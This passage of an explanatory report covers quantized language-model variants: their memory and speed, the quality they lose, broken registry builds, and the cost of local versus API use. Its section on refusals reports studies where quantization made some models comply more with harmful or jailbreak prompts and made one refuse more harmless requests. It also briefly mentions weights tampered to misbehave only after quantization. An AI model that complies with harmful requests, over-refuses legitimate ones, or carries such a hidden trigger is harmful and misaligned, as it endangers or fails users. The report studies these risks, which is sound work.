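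Quantization does not speed up prompt processing. The program processes many prompt tokens together and uses each weight for all of them, so calculation limits the speed. It processes prompts 11 per cent more slowly with the Q4_K_M file than with the 16-bit one. Someone who gives a model long documents and wants short answers will notice less of a speed-up than someone who asks for long texts.

Speculative decoding uses the same effect to get around the bandwidth limit. A small, fast component predicts the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass. When the predictions are right, the full model produces several tokens while reading its weights only once. The extra layers in Qwen3.8-27B that bartowski keeps in Q4_0 are for speculative decoding.

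### Mixture-of-experts models

A dense model, such as Qwen3.8-27B, uses all of its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into groups called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. All the experts have to fit in memory, so the total number of parameters determines how much memory the user needs. The hardware reads only the chosen experts, so speed depends on the number of active parameters, which are those used for each token.

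Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF* reproduces Alibaba's description of one such model, published in August 2026. The model has 125 billion parameters, with 6 billion active for each token. Each layer has 512 experts, and a token uses ten of them plus one that is always on. The model needs about 4.6 times as much memory as the 27-billion-parameter dense model at the same precision, but reads 4.5 times less data per token.

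That makes it practical to keep part of the model outside the graphics card, which is called offloading. Ordinary computer memory (RAM) is cheaper and easier to expand than a card's memory, but much slower. A typical desktop's RAM delivers perhaps 80 GB per second, less than a tenth of the bandwidth of a fast card. Offloading therefore slows a dense model badly. Suppose a 24 GB card holds 22 GB of the 8-bit Qwen3-32B file, and RAM holds the remaining 12.8 GB. For each token, reading the card's share takes 0.022 seconds and reading the RAM's share takes 0.16. The model can then generate at most 5.5 tokens per second, and reading the 37 per cent of the weights in RAM takes 88 per cent of the time.

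Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has a component that doesn't need fast memory. Besides its 125 billion main parameters, it has a table of another 51 billion that stores extra information about sequences of two or three tokens. The Qwen team explains in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) that the text alone determines which entries the model needs. The program can therefore fetch them from slower storage in advance, while the card does other work. Experts are harder to fetch in advance because the router chooses them only when the text reaches their layer. The table has 20 million rows of 2,560 numbers, so a lookup involves only kilobytes.

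A 2-bit build lets a well-equipped home computer run this model, whose original would need a server with several data-centre cards. The build is by ISTA-DASLab, a research group in Austria, and is offered by LocalAI, a program for running models locally with a gallery of over 2,300 ready-made models. The download is 67 GB, compared with 360 GB for the original. A 29 GB compressed version of the table stays on disk, and the other 38 GB is split between RAM and the graphics card. The experts alone take 34 GB of RAM, and the rest of the system needs about 10 GB more. The recommended card has at least 12 GB of memory.

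The 38 GB works out to about 2.4 bits for each of the 125 billion parameters. Only 6 billion of them are active for each token, so generating a token requires reading 1.8 GB. Even if all of that came from RAM at 80 GB per second, the limit would be 44 tokens per second. The dense Qwen3.8-27B has a file less than half the size, at 17.77 GB, but all of it must be read for each token, so the same RAM would limit it to 4.5 tokens per second.

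Republishers can make very different choices about the same model. *Qwen3.8 Flash Next NVFP4* uses a 4-bit format for recent Nvidia cards, but quantizes only the experts. The table of short sequences stays at 16 bits and takes up 102.4 GB of the repository's 186.4 GB. LocalAI's gallery also lists a build that drops half of the experts and keeps those most useful for programming. It needs 32 GB of RAM, but is weaker at other tasks and in languages other than English.

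On computers with less RAM, some of LocalAI's larger builds read experts from a solid-state drive (SSD) as they need them. According to the gallery, this "works and is much slower". If a fast drive delivers 7 GB per second, reading 1.8 GB for each token takes about a quarter of a second, which limits the model to about four tokens per second. All of these builds depend on Strata, an experimental engine by the developer Niko1221. A user who wants to run a model this large on a home computer therefore relies on two parties other than Alibaba, one for the weights and one for the software.

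### What remains out of reach

A desktop computer with a 24 GB graphics card and 128 GB of RAM is expensive but still consumer hardware. It has 152 GB of memory in total, and the operating system and the cache need some of that. The table applies the formulas to five open-weight mixture-of-experts models, at the 4.85 bits of a typical 4-bit file and the 2.43 bits of ISTA-DASLab's build. The sizes of the DeepSeek models come from Latent.Space's *[AINews] DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6T-A49B) and Flash (284B-A13B), Base and Instruct* (2026), and the size of the largest Qwen model comes from Unsloth's catalogue.

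| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory at 4.85 bits | Memory at 2.43 bits | Read per token at 2.43 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (without its table) | 125 billion | 6 billion | 76 GB | 38 GB | 1.8 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 172 GB | 86 GB | 3.9 GB |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 241 GB | 121 GB | 5.2 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 970 GB | 486 GB | 14.9 GB |
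| Largest Qwen model | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 1,455 GB | 729 GB | 28.9 GB |

This computer can run Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at four bits. It can hold DeepSeek V4 Flash at about 3.5 bits, which takes 124 GB, but Qwen3.5-397B-A17B only at around two bits, with a greater loss of accuracy. The two largest models do not fit even at two bits. The computer could read their experts from a fast SSD, but at 7 GB per second DeepSeek V4 Pro would take about two seconds per token, or 18 minutes for a 500-token answer, and the largest Qwen model would take about 34 minutes. Anyone who wants to use these two models at a reasonable speed needs server hardware or an API.

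Large dense models are also impractical. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, takes up 249.1 GB at Q4_K_M, about as much as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B would at four bits. But a computer running the Llama model has to read all of that for every token, 24 times as much as it would read for the Qwen model. Even a computer with enough RAM to hold the Llama model would need about three seconds per token.

Switching to a newer, smaller model can save more memory than quantizing a large one. Willison quotes Qwen's claim that Qwen3.6-27B beats Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on all major coding benchmarks. If that is right, a programmer could replace the 807 GB older model with the 55.6 GB newer one, reducing the size by a factor of 14.5. Quantizing the newer model to 4 bits reduces it by a further factor of 3.3, to 16.8 GB. Without quantization, it would not fit on a 24 GB card.

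## How much quality does a compressed copy lose?

At about four bits per weight, a copy of a mid-sized model usually scores within a point or two of the original on standard tests. At three bits the loss becomes noticeable, and at two bits some copies still work well while others produce nothing usable. Compression generally harms small models more than large ones, and maths more than general knowledge. Most of these results are averages, and the details they leave out depend on the measure.

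### Measuring the loss

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts an existing text. A program feeds the text to the model and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Testers often measure it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, although Qwen's documentation warns that this is not a good test for instruction-tuned models.

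Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the copy directly with the original. At each position in a text, it uses the probabilities that the original (p) and the copy (q) give to every possible next token:

KL divergence = sum of p × ln(p ÷ q)

KL divergence can detect changes that perplexity misses. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the copy gives them 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. If the text continues with the first token, both models get the same perplexity, but the KL divergence is 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.1 × ln 0.5 = 0.07, whereas identical probabilities would give zero. This is why localbench prefers KL divergence in *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*. Unsloth's *Dynamic 2.0 GGUFs* calls perplexity "incorrect" for this purpose because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. llama.cpp can compute KL divergence, but the tester must first run the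 original model, as calibration also requires, and record its outputs.

Task scores are closer to what users care about, but they can also hide changes. If the original answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the copy gets eight of those wrong but seven others right, the score falls by one point even though 15 answers have flipped. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) cites a study of social bias in 50 quantized models, in which up to 21 per cent of responses flipped between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same. It also cites a study in which compression lowered a model's Japanese scores by 1.7 per cent on automatic tests but by 16 per cent in human ratings.

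8-bit copies, which republishers often call "effectively lossless", behave much like the original model on average, but most of their replies are worded differently. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave three small models harmful requests along with the first words of a reply. Only 7 to 35 per cent of the 8-bit copies' replies matched the original's token for token, but the share of harmful replies did not change significantly.

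### Bit width, task and model size

In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) quantized Llama 3.1 8B to 13 GGUF levels and ran the same tests on every file. The table shows six of the levels. GSM8K tests school maths, MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. The average also includes tests of common sense and truthfulness.

| Level | Size saved | GSM8K | MMLU | IFEval | Average of five | Perplexity |
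|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | – | 77.6 | 63.5 | 78.9 | 69.5 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 47% | 77.5 | 63.4 | 78.8 | 69.4 | 7.33 |
| Q6_K | 59% | 78.2 | 63.2 | 77.6 | 69.2 | 7.35 |
| Q5_K_M | 64% | 78.5 | 62.8 | 78.7 | 69.4 | 7.40 |
| Q4_K_M | 69% | 77.4 | 62.4 | 79.1 | 69.2 | 7.56 |
| Q3_K_M | 75% | 73.2 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 68.1 | 7.96 |
| Q3_K_S | 77% | 68.3 | 59.3 | 73.9 | 65.5 | 8.96 |

Compression down to Q4_K_M lowers the average score by only 0.3 points. GSM8K, the maths test, has about 1,300 problems, so chance can move a score by about a point, and the copies that beat the original are probably not better at maths. At Q3_K_S, the maths score falls by 9.3 points, while the common-sense score falls by 0.6. This may be because a maths solution has several steps, and one wrong step can spoil the answer. Q3_K_S is also a poor choice compared with Q3_K_M, because it is only about 0.3 GiB smaller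 and scores almost five points lower in maths.

Below three bits, the method matters more than the number of bits. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) reports a perplexity of 11.0 for the original Llama 3.2 3B. Compressing it with GPTQ raises this to 12.0 at about four bits, 15.2 at three and 358 at two, while another method, HPTQ, reaches 22.6 at two bits. Giving the most sensitive parts of a model more bits also helps. *GAMMA* (2026) reports that a method that learns how to distribute the bits gives Qwen3-8B an average score of 76.8 at 2.5 bits, about the same as a uniform 3-bit copy (76.3).

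Compression tends to harm smaller models more. Singh and colleagues tested 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters on 429 rare English words, asking each model to define every word and use it in a sentence. At Q2_K, every model below two billion parameters gave 20 to 67 per cent fewer correct definitions than before compression, while most models above about three billion lost little. Qwen2.5, for example, gave 67 per cent fewer correct definitions at 1.5 billion parameters and 4 per cent fewer at 7 billion. At Q4_K_M, the researchers found no significant damage in any model with at least a billion parameters.

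The small models mostly went on using words they could no longer define. At 16 bits, IBM's Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. At Q2_K it answered that "dirge" was not an official English word, but still wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". A user can easily miss this kind of error, and perplexity is a poor measure of it. Perplexity rose by similar amounts in two copies, 48 and 45 per cent, but the first lost 44 per cent of its definitions and the second only 4 per cent.

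### A larger model or more bits?

A user with a fixed amount of memory can run a larger model at fewer bits per weight or a smaller one at more. The larger model often performs better. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model completes 80.0 per cent of tasks at 4 bits and 81.3 per cent at 16. The 4-bit copy needs roughly 6.5 GB, and it is faster and more accurate than a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, which needs about 8 GB.

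In *Not All Bits Are Equal*, Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for difficult maths. They compared Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters in over 1,700 set-ups, counting the memory used by both the weights and the key-value cache. On AIME25, a mathematics competition, the 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits (8.9 GB of weights) consistently beat the 14-billion one at 4 bits (9.3 GB). The 14-billion model at 8 bits (15.5 GB) also beat the 32-billion one at 4 bits (18.0 GB). On graduate-level science questions, 4-bit models generally made the best use of memory.

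Models that reason at length also gain less from smaller weights. The 4-bit Qwen3-4B has 2.5 GB of weights but needs another 4.4 GB of cache to write 32,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a user who mainly wants help with maths should consider a smaller model at 8 bits before a larger one at 4. They used GPTQ, so the exact crossover may differ for GGUF files.

The best trade-off between model size and precision changes if the developer trains the model for low precision from the start. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) finds that, with such training, the best use of 8 GB is a larger model at only one or two bits per weight. A republisher who rounds finished weights cannot expect the same result, so the developer would have to pay for that training.

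### Faithful copies that do not work

Average scores for working files don't show how often a download fails completely. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) measured how often this happens in the official Ollama library, where each build of a model has its own tag. It covered all 305 tags from 15 model lines that could write code, followed instructions, stated their precision and took up at most 8 GB. Of these, 291 were quantized. It also covered 22 files from popular community repositories on Hugging Face.

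Patodiya first tested each file on 15 short Python problems, which typically takes about 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The problems were chosen from those that 23 working builds of Qwen2.5-Coder had all solved. A file became a suspect if it solved at most two of the 15 and the higher-precision builds of the same model solved a median of at least eight. Patodiya then tested the suspects on all 164 problems in the HumanEval+ coding benchmark.

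Seven of the 305 official tags, or 2.3 per cent, failed both tests. Six of them solved none of the 164 problems, and the other solved six. Four were builds of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, two of Llama 3.2 1B and one of Phi-3.5-mini. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit builds of models with no more than four billion parameters. Only 48 of the tags were such builds, so their failure rate was 14.6 per cent.

The broken models still run without crashing. When Patodiya asked one of the Qwen builds for a one-line function, it wrote a fluent introduction, the function's name and a description, but left out the code to perform the task.

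To find the cause, Patodiya downloaded the original Qwen and Phi weights and quantized them at the same levels as the library's files, without an importance matrix. In all five files, every table of weights exactly matched the library's copy, though Phi required setting 32 tables to a precision that llama.cpp no longer uses by default. The library's files were therefore intact, but the quantization method used to make them did not work for these models.

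In the first version of the study, Patodiya compared the files with bartowski's, which use an importance matrix, and wrongly called the library's conversions defective. The two Llama failures remain unexplained. The original model is behind a licence gate, and Patodiya did not rebuild the converted files.

Adding an importance matrix rescued most of the Qwen builds:

| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Problems solved without a matrix | Problems solved with one |
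|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 0 of 164 | 106–113 |
| Q3_K_S | 0 of 164 | 13–30 |
| Q3_K_M | 0 of 164 | 76–89 |
| Q3_K_L | 0 of 164 | 80–86 |

The library's 4-bit build solves 132 problems, so even the calibrated copies lose a lot. Patodiya could not explain why the smallest file does best after calibration. An importance matrix built from Python code led to 6 to 13 more correct solutions at each level than one built from Wikipedia, which fits Qwen's advice to use sample text from the intended field. Phi-3.5-mini improved less, from 21 solved problems to 37, while its 4-bit build solves 74.

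Model size and recipe do not fully predict these failures. Builds of the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B at the same levels, made without an importance matrix, solved 13 to 15 of the 15 screening problems. But passing the screen doesn't rule out serious damage. The model's Q2_K build solved only 10 of 49 further problems, while a 4-bit build solved 28.

Measuring perplexity would have revealed the five failures that Patodiya rebuilt. The Qwen Q2_K file had a perplexity of 66,391, against 11.5 at 16 bits. But one of the rescued Qwen builds still solved 76 problems with about six times the original's perplexity, so a high value is a reason to test a file but does not prove that it is useless.

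The count of seven is a minimum. All 12 builds of deepseek-coder-1.3B did badly, including the 16-bit one, so comparing them with each other could not reveal a defect. On the other hand, Patodiya tested 66 tags that had passed the screen on more coding problems, and all 66 worked. Since the tests covered only Python, a file that passed could still fail at other tasks.

Of the 22 community files, 20 worked. The other two, both copies of deepseek-coder-6.7B, lacked a chat template, so Ollama used a generic one. With the right template, their scores rose from 16 and 18 problems solved to 98 and 101. A user could easily have blamed the low scores on quantization instead of the missing template.

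### Changes in what a model refuses

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and they usually test this on the original, unquantized model. Quantization can change this behaviour without anyone intending it, but researchers disagree about how much it does so and whether it makes refusals more or less likely.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models in 51 combinations of model and format. In ten of these, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while measures of text quality stayed about the same or improved. Seven of the ten were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. Refusal rates changed much less in GGUF files at Q4_K_M and above, by at most 2.7 points when a model was used to judge the replies.

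The quality measures may be part of the problem. A score for similarity to reference answers rose by 8.5 points in the copy with the largest fall, a GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B. Rounding errors are unlikely to improve a model that much, so a steady or rising score of this kind is weak evidence that the copy kept its quality.

Kaya found that compression can shift a model's compliance with harmful requests in either direction. One test supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and checked whether the model continued it. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B went on to write harmful content for 24.2 per cent of requests, against 18.0 per cent for the original, according to a judge model. Kaya's own labels gave a larger but less precise increase of 19.4 percentage points. The other test used 400 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around refusals. The 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8 per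 cent of them, against 45.0 per cent for the original. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift in either test.

The two studies got conflicting results even for the same model and method. Kadadekar reports that GPTQ reduced Llama 3.2 3B's refusals by 21 points, while Kaya found that it reduced compliance with jailbreaks by 5 points. They used different prompts and probably different builds, so both results could be right.

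Kaya's next experiment suggests why builds differ. For the two models that had shifted, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors or replaced them with random noise of the same size. On average, the shuffled and random errors had almost no effect on compliance. The real errors did shift compliance, and the shift grew when Kaya doubled them and seemed to reverse when Kaya flipped their signs. The direction of the shift therefore depends on the particular errors in a build, and a safety test of one 4-bit copy is weak evidence about another. An audit of 66 quantized variants, which Kaya cites, also found no method that was consistently safest.

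A quality check cannot replace a test of refusals. With the rounding errors from compression reduced to half their real size, Llama 3.2 3B predicted text almost exactly as well as the original model, but its rate of complying with jailbreak prompts was already 5.8 percentage points lower.

Kaya and Kadadekar partly agree about Q4_K_M, the level that many home users get by default. Kaya found no significant shift in either of the two models tested, and Kadadekar found only small changes in refusals. Still, one of six Q4_K_M builds failed Kadadekar's wider safety checks, and Kaya did not test files made with an importance matrix, which many republishers use. Neither found a clear change at 8 bits. Both studied models of about seven billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may behave differently. Deliberate tampering, in which someone prepares weights that misbehave only after quantization,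 is a separate risk.

### What users can see before downloading

A download page normally shows a file's size and quantization level, but seldom a test of that file. None of the registries Patodiya examined documented such a test, and Ollama's pages also omitted the quantization recipe. The library kept serving the five rebuilt failures unchanged from August to October 2026. Singh and colleagues know of no standard model card that reports the developer's benchmarks for quantized files as well as for the original.

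Some republishers publish comparisons. Unsloth's *Dynamic 3.0 GGUFs* includes KL divergence results for Qwen3.8-27B and claims over 10 per cent better "top-1" accuracy than every other provider at the same file size. But Unsloth is making this claim about its own product, and localbench's independent comparisons cover only some models.

At about 30 seconds per file, a registry could run Patodiya's basic screen on all 305 tags in roughly two and a half hours on one consumer graphics card, plus download time. Users now have to find the failures themselves, and the most exposed are those who choose 2-bit and 3-bit files because their computers have little memory.

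## When is running a variant cheaper than paying for an API?

Someone who already owns a suitable graphics card can run a 4-bit copy for a few cents of electricity per million tokens. If they have to buy the card at late-2026 prices, they will usually pay more than a hosting company charges to run the same model, unless the card is busy for most of the working day. Most of the large savings that companies report come from switching to open models, which doesn't require downloading a variant or owning the hardware.

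### Three prices for similar work

A user can pay the developer of a closed model (one whose weights are not public), pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model, or run a variant locally. APIs charge for input tokens, which the user sends, and for output tokens, which the model generates. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini cost $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, according to *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing* (2026). The average price is $2.63 per million tokens if a user sends and receives equal numbers of tokens.

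Hosting companies charge much less for open models. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) gives Together AI's prices as $0.10 per million tokens for models with 8 billion parameters and $0.88 for models with 70 billion. Both are about 1.25 cents per billion parameters, which suggests a price of about $0.34 for a 27-billion-parameter model. Other hosts may be cheaper.

The best measurements for local running come from Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*. They ran a 4-bit copy of Google's Gemma 3 27B on an RTX 5090, Nvidia's largest consumer card, with 32 GB of memory. The card handled up to four requests at a time, each with a prompt of 8,192 tokens and an answer of up to 512, and used 864 watt-hours per million output tokens. It also processed about 16 input tokens for each output token, so that energy covered some 17 million tokens in total. At $0.12 per kilowatt-hour,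 the electricity costs 0.6 cents per million tokens, input and output combined. The rest of the computer adds 20 to 40 per cent, which brings the cost to roughly one cent.

### The break-even volume

Local running starts to save money at this volume:

break-even tokens per month = (monthly hardware cost + upkeep) ÷ (API price per token − electricity per token)

In October 2026, an RTX 5090 cost $9,400 in the United States, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026). If the card lasts three years and has no resale value, it costs $261 a month. An hour of upkeep a month, valued at $50, would raise that to $311. If running the card costs $0.01 per million tokens and a hosting company's estimated price is $0.34, the owner breaks even at 311 ÷ (0.34 − 0.01), or about 940 million tokens a month.

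The table repeats this calculation for a workstation with two of these cards and four hours of upkeep, and for a server with one B200 and 20 hours of upkeep. *DumpsterCluster* prices the B200, a data-centre processor, at $75,000. Electricity for the 70-billion-parameter model costs an estimated 3 cents per million tokens on the workstation and 12 cents on the server. The hardware prices leave out the rest of each machine, so the real break-even volumes are higher.

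| Machine | Price of the cards | Cost per month | Model at 4 bits | Break-even against a host | Break-even against GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | $9,400 | $311 | 27 billion parameters | 940 million tokens | 120 million tokens |
| Two RTX 5090s | $18,800 | $722 | 70 billion | 850 million | 280 million |
| One B200 | $75,000 | $3,083 | 70 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.2 billion |

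A person who uses 100,000 tokens a day would pay the host about $1 a month for the 27-billion-parameter model. More than 300 such people would have to share the card for it to be cheaper than the host. Even someone whose programming agent uses ten million tokens a day would pay only about $100 a month.

The machine also has to be fast enough to reach the break-even volume. Knoop and Holtmann measured about 1,675 tokens per second, including the prompts. At that speed, the single card needs 156 hours a month, nearly all of an office's working hours. If a 70-billion-parameter model slows down in proportion to its size and the second card adds no speed, the workstation would have to run about twelve hours a day, including weekends. The server needs to average 1,540 tokens per second around the clock, which only a service with many users will generate.

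Local running compares better against GPT-5.4-mini, but the result also depends on the mix of tokens. With 16 input tokens for each output token, the closed model's average price falls from $2.63 to $0.97, and the single card's break-even volume rises from 120 to about 320 million tokens.

### Many users on one machine

Hosting companies can charge so little because they serve many users in one batch. If 32 users are waiting, the card can read the weights once and generate a token for each of them, instead of rereading the weights for each user.

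In Knoop and Holtmann's tests of Qwen3-8B on one RTX 5090, the card's total output rose when it served more requests at once. With 32 short requests at a time, it generated 2,677 tokens per second, or 84 for each user. With 128, it generated 6,894, or 54 for each user. A single conversation could run at no more than about 390 tokens per second, because the card has to read about 4.6 GB of 4-bit weights for each token and can read 1,800 GB per second. Someone who uses the card alone therefore pays for the whole card but gets less than 6 per cent of the output it reached with 128 requests.

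Batching also saves electricity. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) compares closed cloud models with large open models on a Mac Studio, a desktop computer with 512 GB of memory. The Mac used 5.9 to 10.3 watt-hours per query, while the cloud models used about 1.6, according to an estimate from the literature. The extra electricity costs only about a tenth of a cent per query. The wait matters more, since the cloud models answered in 17 to 51 seconds on average and the Mac took 150 to 260.

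Electricity use per token also varies with the request. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) points out that a longer answer can use less energy per token but more in total, because it spreads the request's fixed energy over more tokens. The one-cent figure above is therefore a guide only for similar work, although electricity would have to cost many times more to change which option is cheaper for a buyer.

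### Published break-even times

Published studies often reach more favourable results for running models locally, mainly because they compare it with closed models and use the list price of the hardware. In *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) calculated how long it would take to recover the hardware cost of running nine open models. EXAONE 4.0 32B, on a $2,000 RTX 5090 in constant use during working hours, would replace about 127 million tokens a month from GPT-5, and the savings would cover the price of the card in 2.3 months.

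The table below keeps their volume and electricity costs but adds the current card price and an estimated hosting price of $0.40 per million tokens for an open model with 32 billion parameters.

| Alternative to local running | Card at $2,000 | Card at $9,400 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.3 months | 11 months |
| A hosted open model of the same size | 4.7 years | 22 years |

The result depends far more on which API the variant is compared with than on the price of the card. EXAONE also scores slightly lower than GPT-5 on the study's benchmarks, so the GPT-5 row compares models of slightly different performance.

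Other assumptions favour running a model locally. Pan and colleagues leave out staff and maintenance costs, and they count two output tokens for each input token. Reversing that ratio would cut the GPT-5 bill by 41 per cent. They also assume that the card generates 200 tokens per second with 8-bit weights that fill its 32 GB of memory. That leaves no room for the key-value cache, and a single user could get at most 56 tokens per second. In practice, the buyer would need a smaller quantized copy and several users at once.

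Pan and colleagues find that larger models can take up to 69 months to break even. That figure is for Kimi-K2 on sixteen data-centre cards, which cost $240,000 in total and would be nearly six years old by then.

Knoop and Holtmann state in their abstract that the hardware pays for itself in under four months at 30 million tokens a day, but their results show that this depends on the hardware's price and the API it replaces. Compared with GPT-5 nano, the cheapest OpenAI model in their comparison, a $500 card would pay for itself in 73 days and a $2,000 RTX 5090 in 292 days. Hardware costing $9,400 would take almost four years, or almost nine compared with a hosted 8-billion-parameter model at $0.10 per million tokens.

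### Renting and buying second-hand

A company can also rent a card by the hour and run the variant it chooses. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) calculates the cost of self-hosting this way as the number of cards times the hourly price times the number of hours. The company avoids buying the card but still pays for idle hours. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) puts the cost of an owned A800, an 80 GB data-centre card, at about $0.79 an hour, and that of comparable rented cards at $2.82 to $5.64. At the lowest rent, 176 working hours cost $496. To beat a host that charges $0.88 per million tokens, the card would have to process about 890 tokens per second throughout those hours. Pan and colleagues assume only 190 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model on a similar card.

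Old hardware can cost considerably less to buy. *DumpsterCluster* describes 128 second-hand V100 cards bought for $60 each, or $7,680. Running an 8-billion-parameter model, they produce about 3.6 times as many tokens as one $75,000 B200, or about 35 times as many per dollar of hardware. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the per-dollar advantage falls to about 3.2 times. These comparisons leave out electricity, which matters more for old cards, and the work of keeping 128 of them running.

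### The memory-chip shortage

A shortage has made graphics cards much more expensive during 2026. At the RTX 5090's list price of $1,999, the single card in the first table would break even at 320 million tokens a month instead of 940 million. The shortage has therefore roughly tripled the number of tokens a buyer must process each month to break even.

The price increase differs between countries. TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) reports that the lowest German price in September was over €5,200, about 2.5 times the list price there, while the American price was 4.7 times the American list price. The American figure may also reflect how few cards are for sale. TechRadar's *'GPU pricing to climb significantly' warns PC maker* found that the American retailer Newegg offered the card only through third-party sellers, at close to $9,000. Prices of cheaper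 cards have risen too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest card in stock in ten countries, found that prices rose by 35 per cent in three months.

AI data centres are the main cause. This year they will take roughly 70 per cent of the world's DRAM, the standard type of working memory, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. Memory makers earn more from the high-bandwidth memory in data-centre cards, so they are moving production towards it. Micron's chief executive expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. Hosting companies also buy memory, but they can spread a price rise over far more tokens than a home user can.

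The shortage makes buying a card less attractive, but it makes quantization more valuable to people who buy one anyway. An RTX 5080, with 16 GB, costs $2,200 in the United States, and moving up to the 32 GB card costs another $7,200, compared with about $1,000 at list prices. Someone who can make do with a 3-bit copy on the smaller card now saves seven times as much, and is more likely to accept the loss of quality.

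People who bought their card before the shortage, perhaps for games, pay only for electricity, though they also spend their own time. If they would otherwise sell the card, they also give up the resale money, which is now a large sum. If they would keep it for games anyway, they give up nothing by also running a model on it. For a new buyer, a good resale price in three years would lower the monthly cost, but if the shortage ended, the card would be worth far less than they paid.

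### Savings from open models, quantization and local running

Knoop and Holtmann regard 30 million tokens a day, or 900 million a month, as moderate use for a small team. The table compares the monthly bill of a department that uses this much with that of the person who uses 100,000 tokens a day, under the same assumptions as before.

| Way of running a model | One person | Department |
|---|---|---|
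| GPT-5.4-mini by API | $8 | $2,363 |
| Open 27-billion model from a host | $1 | $306 |
| 16-bit original on three new RTX 5090s | $833 | about $850 |
| 4-bit copy on one new RTX 5090 | $311 | $320 |
| 4-bit copy on an RTX 5090 already owned | $50, nearly all for time | $59 |

Switching from the closed model to the hosted open one saves the department $2,057 a month, or 87 per cent. Buying a card to run the same open model locally saves nothing further. Knoop and Holtmann consider Gemma 3 27B close to GPT-5 mini in ability, but GPT-5.4-mini is newer than GPT-5 mini, so part of the price difference may reflect better answers from the closed model.

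Quantization saves money mainly by reducing the number of graphics cards needed. Knoop and Holtmann could not fit the 16-bit model on any of their machines, the largest of which had two RTX 5090s, so the table assumes three. The 4-bit copy saves the department about $530 a month compared with running the original locally. On the same card, a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-8B generated 58 per cent more tokens per second than the original and used 41 per cent less energy per token, but the energy saving is worth only about two cents per million output tokens.

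*Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing* gives an example using a laptop-class card. Processing 100,000 sensor readings a day would cost $32.10 with GPT-5.4-mini, but only $0.064 in electricity with Phi-4-mini, a small open model. The electricity figure excludes the price of the card, and the comparison doesn't account for any difference in accuracy. At Together AI's price for an 8-billion-parameter model, the same tokens would cost at most $4.28, so users could get at least 87 per cent of the saving without running the model locally.

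### AT&T and companies that are still testing

The American telecommunications company AT&T used open models to cut the cost of coding and some other advanced tasks by as much as 56 per cent, with a 2 per cent drop in quality, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Information. AT&T did this with a router, a program that estimates how hard each query is and sends the easier ones to a cheaper model. If the cheaper models cost 84 per cent less than the closed ones, a company would save 56 per cent by moving two-thirds of its spending on those tasks to them, without quantizing anything or owning a graphics card.

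Andy Markus, AT&T's chief data and AI officer, has also given higher figures. In Mint's *Why AT&T Is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI*, he cited savings of 80 to 90 per cent in certain applications. In The Indian Express' *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*, he said AT&T had cut its AI costs by up to 80 per cent compared with earlier in the year, with open models handling 40 per cent of use. AT&T could save that much overall only if this 40 per cent had previously made up most of the bill, or if it had also cut costs in other ways. All of these figures are maximums that the company chose to report, and nobody outside it seems to have checked them.

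AT&T also runs some open models in its own data centres, which Markus says reduces costs further, though he gives no amount. This is plausible because the company uses 45 billion tokens a day, more than 300 times the break-even volume of the B200 server in the first table. AT&T still expects to use both hosted models and models on its own machines.

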